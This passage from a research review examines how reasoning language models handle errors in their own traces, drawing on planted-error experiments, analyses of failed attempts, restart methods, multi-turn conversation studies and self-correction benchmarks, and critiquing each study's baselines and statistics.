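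Two further experiments varied how much of a failed attempt the model had to keep. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter non-reasoning model and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model continue from the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their own wrong responses. For most of these responses, keeping just the first 20% significantly reduced accuracy, and keeping more reduced it further.

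*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed attempts by Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026 at ten points. In the examples it shows, the model usually succeeded when it continued from early cuts, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. The point at which recovery becomes hard probably depends on where the damaging step occurred in that attempt, so it may not be a fixed share of the trace.

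### Choice of baseline

The 40%, 20-point and 3.7-to-11.4-point losses measure the effect of a bad start against different baselines, so their sizes are not directly comparable. The first compares bad starts with good ones, while the other two compare bad starts with ordinary attempts, many of which also start badly.

Suppose a share q of a model's attempts start well. If G is its accuracy after a good start and B its accuracy after a bad one, its overall accuracy is:

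A = qG + (1 − q)B

The loss from forcing a bad start is then:

A − B = q(G − B)

If accuracy is 40 percentage points higher after a good start than after a bad one, and half of all attempts start well, forcing a bad start lowers accuracy by 20 points, about the drop in *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*. When Liao and colleagues built LaBoR, 172 of the 667 first steps (26%) led directly to a correct answer. With that share of good starts and the same 40-point gap, the drop would be about 10 points, near the top of the range they found.

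The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and defined a bad start differently, but the three figures could come from errors with similar effects.

### Differences between the designs

Von Recum and colleagues tested models that had been on course to answer correctly, so the choice of baseline doesn't explain why they found so little damage. Their design differs from the others in several ways.

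| Experiment | Problems | Length of planted text | Position | Plausibility | Contains an answer? | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Recum and colleagues, wrong steps | Solved by all nine models | One step | 10% to 90% of the way through a correct trace | Meant to sound plausible | Not by design | A different, non-reasoning model |
| Yang and colleagues | Mixed difficulty | 10% to 100% of a trace; rambling is short | Start | From obviously off-topic to a convincing wrong solution | Full-length traces usually do | Distilled R1 models; researchers wrote the rambling |
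| Liao and colleagues, altered solution | Competition problems with a correct solution to alter | A whole written solution | Start | High, with only the result changed | Yes | The tested model, edited by researchers |
| LaBoR | Hard competition problems | 344 to 3,928 tokens | Start | High, since a model made the error itself | Sometimes | The 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 |
| *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* | Competition problems solved some of the time | First 15% of a failed attempt | Start | High | Not by design | The tested model |

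Von Recum and colleagues planted short errors in reasoning traces for problems that even a 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve. Those problems were probably easy for a 32-billion-parameter model, which also had some correct reasoning of its own to return to. In the other experiments, the planted text was longer, came at the start of the trace, or concerned harder problems, and often all three were true.

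### Difficulty and position

Jia and Mu tested several of these differences separately. They altered one step in a correct solution and measured how often this led to a wrong final answer, mainly using Gemma-2-9B-IT, a non-reasoning model. To separate difficulty from the type of error, they compared grade-school problems from GSM8K with a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

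| Planted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operation | 3.9% wrong | 64.5% wrong |
| Misleading statement in words | 6.5% wrong | 18.6% wrong |

Both kinds of error did more harm on the harder task. In Jia and Mu's statistical model of all their data, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for only 0.8%.

The table doesn't support such an uneven split. On multistep arithmetic, an altered number was 46 points more harmful than a misleading statement. Misleading statements did less harm on this task (18.6%) than on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole (40.9%), even though the paper's analysis places the task in the hardest of four levels. A better conclusion is that an error does the most harm when the task is hard for the model and later steps depend on the altered value.

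Their cleaner evidence on difficulty comes from multiple-choice questions in 29 subjects, with the same format and types of error throughout. The share of answers that became wrong ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts".

Errors also did more harm the earlier they were planted. Those planted a quarter of the way through a solution led to wrong answers in 33.5% of cases, compared with 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three quarters. This is partly, but not entirely, because early errors have more steps after them. The size of a numerical error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number did about as much harm as doubling it.

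Training for reasoning may also help. The 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 followed planted errors to a wrong answer in only 2.7% to 16.8% of cases, depending on the benchmark, even though its normal accuracy was mostly below Gemma's. But Jia and Mu planted the errors in the solution the model wrote after it had finished reasoning, so this result provides little evidence about recovery in the middle of a long trace.

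Planted errors can greatly reduce accuracy even on easy problems. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, also used GSM8K, but gave 13 open and closed models the first part of a worked solution with a false equation in it, such as "9 × 4 = 15". Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, while larger ones lost much less. Gemma almost always recovered on the same dataset, so the problems' difficulty alone can't explain the contrast. The two studies tested different models, and Jia and Mu altered a solution the model had written itself, while *Fragile Thoughts* used solutions from the dataset.

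### Answers in the planted text

A model may also copy a wrong answer without following the reasoning before it. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested this by giving models complete solutions to GSM8K problems. The steps were either correct or corrupted, and the last line stated either the right answer or a wrong one. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave the right answer.

| Steps | Right answer in last line | Wrong answer in last line |
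|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 35% |
| Corrupted | 99% | 5% |

The last line of the trace affected the model's answer far more than the steps before it. Corrupting the steps made almost no difference when the last line gave the right answer, but when it gave a wrong one, correct steps kept the model from error only about a third of the time.

Larger models did better in a related test where the steps were correct but the last line was wrong. Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B 1% of the time. But Garcia used a more forceful last line for Qwen2.5-7B than for the two larger models, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

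Garcia's models read a finished solution, whereas a model continuing its own trace has a chance to check it. Still, copying could explain much of the damage from Liao and colleagues' altered solutions and Yang and colleagues' full-length incorrect openings. It can't explain the effect of short irrelevant openings, which usually end long before any answer appears.

### Text that fits the trace

An error that looks out of place may also be easier to reject. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of inserting a sentence into a reasoning trace. The first was to insert a sentence written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different context. The second was to sample many possible next sentences from the model and insert one with the meaning they wanted.

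Text inserted from elsewhere often had little effect on the model's later decisions, even when the same model had written it. Sentences sampled at the point of insertion changed those decisions much more. The effect therefore seems to depend on how well a sentence fits the preceding text, rather than on whether the model wrote it. The main tests involved decisions about how to act in a scenario, so the effect may be different for a wrong step in a calculation.

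If it does carry over, the near-perfect recovery that von Recum and colleagues found is partly due to how they created the errors. A non-reasoning model wrote the wrong steps, and the reasoning models reacted with doubt even when that model's steps were correct. LaBoR and the beginnings of failed attempts avoid this because reasoning models produced those errors while solving problems.

None of these studies tested a reasoning model on problems of known difficulty for that model while varying the length, position and fit of an error independently. A study could do this by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time, sampling a single wrong step from the model itself, and planting it either in the first lines or halfway through a correct trace. Repeating the test with a wrong passage of a thousand tokens would show how much of the damage comes from the error itself and how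 much from the reasoning already built on it.

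## Errors that models make on their own

Researchers can't choose where a natural error will occur, so they collect finished traces and look for the step where the reasoning went wrong.

### Wrong commitments in failed traces

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, searched 484 failed attempts at hard mathematics problems for the first wrong commitment. They define a wrong commitment as a false assumption, an unjustified leap or an improper simplification that greatly restricts the reasoning after it. Small arithmetic slips don't count. In one of their examples, a model's later reasoning depends on the false assumption that the corners of a polygon all lie on one circle. They call a wrong commitment a thinking trap if later checks and new attempts fail to undo it.

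Each trace was split into paragraphs, and another language model, GLM-4.7, picked out the earliest serious error. GLM-4.7 was also given the correct answer to the problem. Two people checked 100 of its labels, with 93% agreement.

| Model | Failed traces | Share classed as traps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 169 | 92.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 121 | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 108 | 87.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86 | 80.2% |
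| All | 484 | 89.1% |

The 89% figure is probably too high. The judge had to identify "exactly one trap" and could report none only if it found nothing suitable. It also had the correct answer, which showed that each of these traces had failed, and it is easy to find an early step to blame in hindsight.

Chen and colleagues report that 44.4% of traps began in the first fifth of the trace, but this doesn't establish that models make more mistakes near the start. The judge had to choose the earliest serious error, and many failed traces probably contain several. If errors occurred at random positions, a single error would fall in the first fifth 20% of the time, the earlier of two errors 36% of the time, and the earliest of three 49% of the time.

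### Restarting before the error

To test whether these errors caused the failures, Chen and colleagues cut the failed traces at different points and had the model write the rest again. One cut removed the wrong commitment and everything after it. Another kept the commitment and cut at a later passage where the model had questioned it, checked it or proposed a different approach. A third cut was made at a random point. The table shows how often the new attempts reached the right answer.

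| Model | Cut at the wrong commitment | Cut at a later self-repair attempt | Random cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

The 20-billion-parameter model was more than twice as likely to succeed with the error removed from its prefix as when it restarted from a self-repair attempt. This is good evidence that the error was lowering its success rate.

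Even then, 82.5% of the restarts failed. The model had already got these problems wrong once, and many were probably too hard for it even without that particular mistake. A model that restarts just before a false assumption may also make the same assumption again. So the prefix explains some of the failures, but the difficulty of the problems probably explains more.

Some restarts may also have failed because the reasoning was cut in the wrong place. A small trained model predicted where the wrong commitment was. In tests, it identified the exact paragraph only 29% of the time and came within three paragraphs 55% of the time, so some restarts must have kept the error or discarded good work.

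Chen and colleagues also found that models recovered from early errors more often than late ones. When the error was in the first fifth of the trace, 16% to 20% of the continuations that followed it reached the right answer, compared with 10% to 11% when it was in the last fifth. Jia and Mu, by contrast, found that planted errors did more harm the earlier they came. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Chen and colleagues limited the prefix and continuation together to 32,000 tokens, which left a model continuing from late in a long trace less room to start again.

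### An automatic restart method

Chen and colleagues turned the cut-point result into a method called Trap-Aware Adaptive Restart (TAAR). A fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model reads a trace and predicts where the wrong commitment is and how likely the original model is to recover from it without help. If the predicted chance is at least 60%, TAAR leaves the trace unchanged. Otherwise, it cuts the trace just before the predicted error and has the original model continue from there. When the chance is 10% or lower, it also raises the sampling temperature or adds an instruction to rethink the problem from scratch.

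TAAR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across five mathematics and science benchmarks from 64.5% to 69.1%. The 4- and 20-billion-parameter models gained less than 2 points each, and the 120-billion-parameter model fell from 80.6% to 79.2%. TAAR also used 31% more tokens than the ordinary sampling baseline, so extra computing may explain part of the gains.

The predictor works less well on strong models. It flagged a trap in 99% of test traces from the 4-billion-parameter model but in only 56% of those from the 120-billion-parameter model. A strong model's reasoning is also more often worth keeping, so an unnecessary restart does more harm.

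Restarting too readily hurt the 20-billion-parameter model as well. When Chen and colleagues restarted every trace in which the predictor predicted a trap, the model's average on four of the benchmarks was 69.1%, below the 71.5% it reached with no restarts. Some of those traces would evidently have reached the right answer without a restart. Always cutting the trace three quarters of the way through gave 73.1%, almost as good as TAAR's 73.9%, so locating the error precisely added little for this model.

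### Early signs of failure

A wrong commitment might show in the model's confidence before it does in the text. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each token they wrote. They trained a simple classifier to predict from this uncertainty whether the final answer would be wrong, using only the first 128 tokens, then the first 256, and so on up to 2,048, and finally the whole trace.

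One study distinguishes two patterns of failure. In a committed failure, an early part of the trace predicts failure better than the whole trace does, which the study interprets as the model settling on a wrong path and continuing confidently. In persistent uncertainty, the prediction keeps improving until the end of the trace. The study classed 14 of 23 combinations of model and benchmark as committed and nine as persistent. The models ranged from the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

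Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, but the definition of a committed case guaranteed 14 of those successes. A case counted as committed only if an early part of the trace did better than the whole, which is also what they predicted for committed cases. They also chose the best of several early cut-offs, which makes a positive result more likely by chance. The early part's average advantage was only 0.013 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction.

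An early signal of failure doesn't have to come from a commitment, because a model may be uncertain in its first 500 tokens when the problem is hard. The same model also showed different patterns on different benchmarks. For example, gpt-oss-20b was classed as committed on competition mathematics and persistent on grade-school problems.

A model that has committed to a wrong path might give the same wrong answer each time it is asked, which would make agreement between its attempts misleading. Thoria and colleagues tested this on three models with 15 attempts per question. Even for the model they classed as committed, agreement between attempts predicted failure much better than token uncertainty did, so its wrong answers must have varied a good deal from one attempt to the next.

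In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) used a more direct measure on multiple-choice questions about images. They recorded which option the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL favoured when stopped before it began reasoning, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and at the end. In 33.8% of its errors, the model already favoured its final, wrong option by the halfway point and did not switch afterwards, a pattern they call premature commitment.

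On average, the correct option was slightly ahead before the reasoning started and behind a quarter of the way through, so the reasoning seems to have pushed the model towards the wrong option in many cases. But the 33.8% of errors also includes any questions on which the wrong option led from the start. In the other two thirds of errors, the model either changed its preference during the second half of the reasoning or settled on the wrong option only then.

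### Stronger models and weaker models' traces

Von Recum and colleagues showed that a strong model could continue a weak model's trace after a planted error, but those traces had originally led to correct answers. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case. They cut a weaker model's trace at several points and asked that model to answer immediately from each partial trace. When the answer was wrong, they gave the partial trace to a stronger model, which either answered immediately or reasoned further first.

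The models were Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and the two gpt-oss models. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects and has up to ten options per question. The table shows how often the stronger model in each pair answered correctly, with a range across pairs.

| Benchmark and share of the trace kept | Immediate answer | Answer after more reasoning |
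|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, first 20% | 21–34% | 43–68% |
| GPQA Diamond, first 80% | 16–25% | 26–50% |
| MMLU-Pro, first 20% | 14–30% | 46–69% |
| MMLU-Pro, first 80% | 9–24% | 21–45% |

On GPQA Diamond, the immediate answers were about as accurate as random guessing (25%). Further reasoning helped in every pair. But after seeing 80% of the weaker model's trace, the stronger model still repeated its wrong answer on 30% to 57% of the GPQA questions.

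The drop between 20% and 80% of the trace is harder to interpret. A weaker model that gives a wrong answer early on may not have made a mistake, because it may not have finished reasoning. If its answer is still wrong at 80%, the question is probably harder, so the stronger model would do worse on it even without the bad trace. To separate the effect of the bad trace from the difficulty of the questions, we would need to know how well the stronger model does on the same questions when it starts from scratch.

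Reasoning can also introduce errors. On 7% to 11% of GPQA questions, models answered correctly with no reasoning but incorrectly after the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, the figure was 4% to 5%. Many more answers changed from wrong to correct, and reasoning raised overall accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points.

### Early assumptions in conversations

In a conversation, a model may have to commit before it has all the facts, much like a reader of the deer sentence. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for tasks such as word problems and coding exercises into pieces. In one conversation, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes.

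Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, the average score was 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The reasoning models o3 and R1 did no better than the others. The models could usually still do the task, but the result depended heavily on how the conversation went. Their best runs were only 16% worse, while the gap between their best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled.

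Laban and colleagues attribute this largely to premature answers. In the coding and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 points out of 100 when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This correlation doesn't establish that answering early lowers scores, because models may answer early more often on some problems than on others.

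Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the earlier conversation hurts performance. When the user restated every detail in one message at the end of the conversation, GPT-4o averaged 76.6 on four tasks, up from 59.1 without the restatement. It averaged 90.9 when it received the same list of details with no conversation before it. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the 14-point difference must come from the earlier conversation.

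*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), a reply to Laban and colleagues, reasonably objects that a tentative early answer isn't simply a mistake, and that the simulated users never correct a wrong assumption, though a real person often would.

Newer models still have the problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team reran the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found that accuracy fell by up to 33%, although some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

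Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five did worse when the instruction arrived in pieces. To test how much of this loss came from the model's own earlier replies, they replaced each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages the same, and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks scored as right or wrong, 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) became successes, and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) became failures.

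The net gain was 108 conversations out of 1,924, or 5.6 percentage points. This measures the effect better than the 50.9% does, because some of the failures would probably have succeeded on an unedited rerun. Removing the replies helped a lot when the model had to call software tools but hurt in coding, where an earlier draft may be worth keeping.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in selected failures. In 48.4% of the failures scored as right or wrong, at least one replacement led to a success. Some of these successes may be luck, because each conversation had about six replies to try, and when the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential replacements, only 72% had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

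### What failed traces leave out

Li and colleagues kept the successful conversations, so they could count how many their change turned into failures. Chen and colleagues' 484 traces contain only failures, so they leave out any case in which a model made a wrong commitment, corrected it and reached the right answer.

The 89% is therefore the share of failures that contain a wrong commitment. It doesn't tell us how many wrong commitments lead to failure. Imagine two models that each write 1,000 traces, 400 of which contain a wrong commitment:

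| | Model that often recovers | Model that never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with a wrong commitment | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, right in the end | 300 | 0 |
| Of these, wrong in the end | 100 | 400 |
| Other failures | 12 | 49 |
| Share of failures with a wrong commitment | 89% | 89% |

The first model recovers from 75% of its wrong commitments and the second from none, but a researcher who looked only at failures would get the same figure for both.

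Including the successes doesn't solve the whole problem, because hard problems produce both bad starts and bad endings, as in Liao and colleagues' comparison of first steps. Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard, and that within each group, attempts are equally likely to end correctly however they start. On easy problems, 10% of attempts start badly and 95% end correctly. On hard ones, 60% start badly and 30% end correctly. If we pool all the attempts, those with a bad start are right 39% of the time and those with a good start 75%, a gap of 36 percentage points even though the start had no effect on the outcome.

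Iwase and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing right and wrong traces on the same questions, but they didn't locate errors within the traces, so their figures are not recovery rates.

Chen and colleagues' larger collection comes closer to providing one. For training TAAR, they gathered a trace from each of the four models on 1,500 problems, including traces that ended correctly. Their counts imply that the judge marked a wrong commitment in 3,639 of the 4,680 usable traces, and they also put limits on how many of these 3,639 reached the right answer:

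- **At least about 14%.** In 406 traces, the judge saw no correction but the answer was right. Another 313 marked traces came from 200 problems that three of the four models solved. Those problems produced at most 200 wrong traces, so at least 113 of the 313 were right. Together that makes 519.
- **At most about 35%.** The models solved the problems 2,050 times in total, and 771 of the usable correct traces had no wrong commitment. That leaves no more than 1,279.

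These limits are rough because the judge may have marked harmless steps as wrong commitments, and the researchers had chosen problems that at least one model failed. Chen and colleagues discarded the 406 traces as inconsistent before training. Some were probably mislabelled, but others may have been silent recoveries.

A true recovery rate would need a sample built like this:

1. Collect many attempts at each problem, and keep both the right and the wrong ones.
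2. Have the judge assess each step without seeing the rest of the trace or its final answer.
3. Keep only errors that would give a wrong answer if carried forward correctly.
4. Count how many of the traces with such an error still reach the right answer.

The result would apply to the model and problems tested. Researchers could then restart each trace many times from just before and just after the error to find out how much of the failure rate is due to the error itself. The success rate from before the error would show how hard the rest of the problem is for that model, and the drop after it would show how much the error reduced the model's chance of success.

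## Self-correction benchmarks

To recover from an error, a model needs several abilities, and it may have some without the others. Suppose a trace for the cafeteria problem starts with 28 apples instead of 23 and ends with 14. A benchmark can test whether a model is able to:

1. judge that the solution is wrong
2. locate the first error, which is the line about 28 apples
3. repair the solution once someone has pointed to that line
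4. do all of this unprompted, while it is still writing

The common claim that language models can't correct themselves comes largely from tests of the first three abilities in 2023 and 2024. Most of the models tested had no training in long reasoning.

### Asking a model to review its answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again using the review. The models reviewed and revised their answers twice, with no indication of whether they were correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions.

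| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |

Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same kind of review, but they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right. With the key, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on GSM8K and GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Random guessing could produce most of the CommonSenseQA gain. Each question has five options, so a model that guessed among the options it hadn't tried would fix half of its wrong answers in two attempts, which would bring GPT-3.5 to 87.9%.

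Huang and colleagues also tested a method in which copies of ChatGPT debate each other's answers. With nine responses per question, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. A review is therefore useful only if it improves on both the first answer and other methods that use the same computing time.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks that are unusually easy to check. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the output of a code interpreter, and after fine-tuning on a lot of data. They concluded that producing good feedback was the weak point in self-correction.

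*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), a case study of a verifying agent that can run Python, illustrates why outside feedback helps. In one competition problem, a DeepSeek model's solution included the claim that its function was never off by more than 1,025,156. The agent set every input to 1 and got an error of 2,049,300, which refutes the claim regardless of the reasoning behind it. The agent also worked on seven answers that left out valid values. It identified missing values in five and ended with a complete answer in four. The sample is very small and covers only three problems.

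### When a review pays off

Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that a review repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The review changes accuracy by:

(1 − a)r − as

Suppose a review repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. If the model starts at 80% accuracy, the review gains 6 points and loses 4, for a net gain of 2. If it starts at 90%, the review gains 3 and loses 4.5, for a net loss of 1.5. If r is the share of wrong answers repaired and s is the share of right answers spoiled, the break-even accuracy is r/(r + s), or about 86% here. At 98%, a review with the same repair rate raises accuracy only if it spoils less than about 0.6% of right answers.

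Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K questions. It answered 191 correctly at first, but only 178 after self-correction, so it changed at least 13 right answers (6.8%) to wrong ones. When the researchers used the answer key to keep it from changing right answers, it corrected four of its nine wrong ones. If it also corrected four without the key, it could change at most four of its 191 right answers (2.1%) to wrong ones without lowering its score.

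Both r, the share of wrong answers a model fixes, and s, the share of right answers it ruins, depend partly on how well the model judges a solution. A model that flags 60% of its wrong answers and fixes half of those has an r of 30%. If it also flags 10% of its right answers and ruins half of those, s is 5%. False alarms matter a great deal when most answers are right, because s then applies to more answers than r does.

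Rejection of correct work is still a problem for much newer models. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge proofs in advanced mathematics. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning effort, rejected 95 valid proofs, and excessive strictness explained 98.9% of these rejections. Strictness is useful to someone who wants a proof with no gaps, but in a self-correction loop it makes the model rewrite correct work.

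### Finding the first error

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately. Their benchmark, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five tasks. In four of the tasks, people without special expertise marked the first wrong step, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the fifth, Dyck languages, which involves closing a series of brackets in the right order. A model scores a point only if it identifies the exact step, or correctly indicates that there is no error.

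Von Recum and colleagues later ran the benchmark on newer models. The table shows their results and GPT-4's scores from the original study, all as percentages.

| Task | GPT-4, whole trace at once | GPT-4, best of three methods | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck languages | 17.1 | 44.3 | 19.6 | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 67.7 | 17.5 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
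| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 72.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 44.3 | 16.1 | 50.7 | 64.3 |

The rise from 17.1% to 88.7% on Dyck languages overstates the progress somewhat. Von Recum and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-4's scores from reading the whole trace at once, but Tyen and colleagues had also asked GPT-4 about one step at a time. That raised its Dyck score to 44.3%, cutting the gap from 72 points to 44. On tracking shuffled objects, GPT-4 with its best method did nearly as well as o3. However, the step-by-step methods led to more false alarms on traces without errors.

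Even so, the improvement is large on three of the five tasks, and the best current models may well score higher than o3, which dates from early 2025. The small distilled R1 model, however, found fewer than one in five errors on three of the tasks, so when such a model fails to recover from a planted error, it may be unable to find the error.

Word sorting remained hard for o3, perhaps partly because it isn't always obvious what counts as an error. In one example from Tyen and colleagues, PaLM 2 is sorting four words and leaves "hypochlorite" out of its ordering at the fourth step, which the benchmark counts as the first error. But the final answer has all four words in the right order, with no mention of the omission in the trace. A model that treated the shorter list as shorthand would be marked wrong. If the omission was a real error, the example is a silent recovery.

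*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets the same task for mathematics, with 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school to Olympiad level. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first error, and a solution stayed in the benchmark only if three of them agreed.

The score combines E, the accuracy on solutions with an error, and C, the accuracy on solutions without one:

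F1 = 2EC / (E + C)

A model that finds 80% of the errors but accepts only 40% of the correct solutions scores 53. A model that reports an error in every solution scores zero.

When ProcessBench came out in December 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. On the hardest set of problems, they scored 53.5 and 82.4. These scores are two years old and shouldn't be taken as current. Researchers still use ProcessBench to compare small models trained to score each step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that labels for individual steps remain especially important for doing well on it.

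Zheng and colleagues also found errors in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that had a correct final answer, and in 51.8% of such solutions on the hardest set. The models may have recovered from some of these errors without mentioning them, but the experts also counted missing justifications as errors, and these need not change the answer.

A model can also identify the step that contains an error but misexplain what is wrong with it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) addresses this with a test built from referees' reports on AI-written proofs of research-level problems. A model gets credit for finding an error only if it also explains the error correctly.

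### Repair when the location is known

For the third ability, Tyen and colleagues cut each of PaLM 2's own traces just before the first error. They had the model rewrite the incorrect step, up to eight times, until it produced a different step, and then finish the trace from there. As a control, they also cut the traces at random steps.

| Task | Wrong answers repaired, cut at the error | Wrong answers repaired, random cut | Right answers spoiled, cut at the error |
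|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Dyck languages | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

The paper's title implies more success than these results show. Knowing the error's location clearly helped, but between 56% and 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong. On four of the five tasks, cutting at a random point produced about half of the gain or more.

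The experiment also doesn't test whether a model can correct a visible error, because the wrong step was no longer in the prefix and nothing in the input indicated that there had been one. PaLM 2 was instead restarting, as in the experiments where Chen and colleagues removed a wrong commitment and found that most new attempts still failed.

The method could spoil a right answer if the original trace reached it despite an error. Tyen and colleagues calculate from their results on shuffled objects that the method would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower another model's from 99% to 92.8%. The 92.8% figure is uncertain because it relies on only 45 traces with right answers, of which the method spoiled three (6.7%).

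### The same error in two places

Self-Correction Bench tests the fourth ability, as LaBoR does with errors that are much harder to escape. Tsui used three sets of errors:

- 286 obviously wrong answers to trivial questions, such as "1 + 1 = 3"
- 1,313 GSM8K solutions in which GPT-4.1 had planted an error
- 448 solutions to harder problems, with errors that another model had really made

Each error appears either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model answers. Tsui counts how often the model reaches the correct final answer in each condition, and defines the blind spot as:

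1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On the GSM8K errors, Llama-3.1-8B reached the correct answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop between these two rates, is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%.

The average blind spot across 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%, but the models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off corrected 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models that allow this kind of test, had an average blind spot of 41.4%.

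The two conditions differ in whether the model has to keep writing, as well as in where the error is. The model must reply to a user's message, and it can do so by solving the problem from scratch without examining the user's mistake. But if its own reply already reads "The answer is 3", the model can stop there, and in Tsui's example it does. So the blind spot shows that a model often fails to use knowledge it has, but part of it may occur because the model stops writing.

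Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. The 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 did slightly better on the GSM8K errors when they were in its own reply (91.6%) than when they were in the user's message (88.9%).

### Training data and conversational role

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that rarely shows anyone making a mistake and correcting it. To test this, Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in several public datasets. The median example contained none in the ordinary instruction datasets, compared with 30 and 170 in two large sets of reasoning traces. These counts don't adjust for length, and reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary replies. "But" and "however" also have many uses besides correcting a mistake.

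Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces. This reduced the model's blind spot by 76.0% across the three sets. Over 98% of the traces were unrelated to mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematical facts.

The 76% figure slightly overstates the improvement. On the GSM8K errors, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's own reply, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when it was in the user's message. Both changes shrink the blind spot, though only the first is an improvement. If the second accuracy had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have fallen to 44% instead of 35%.

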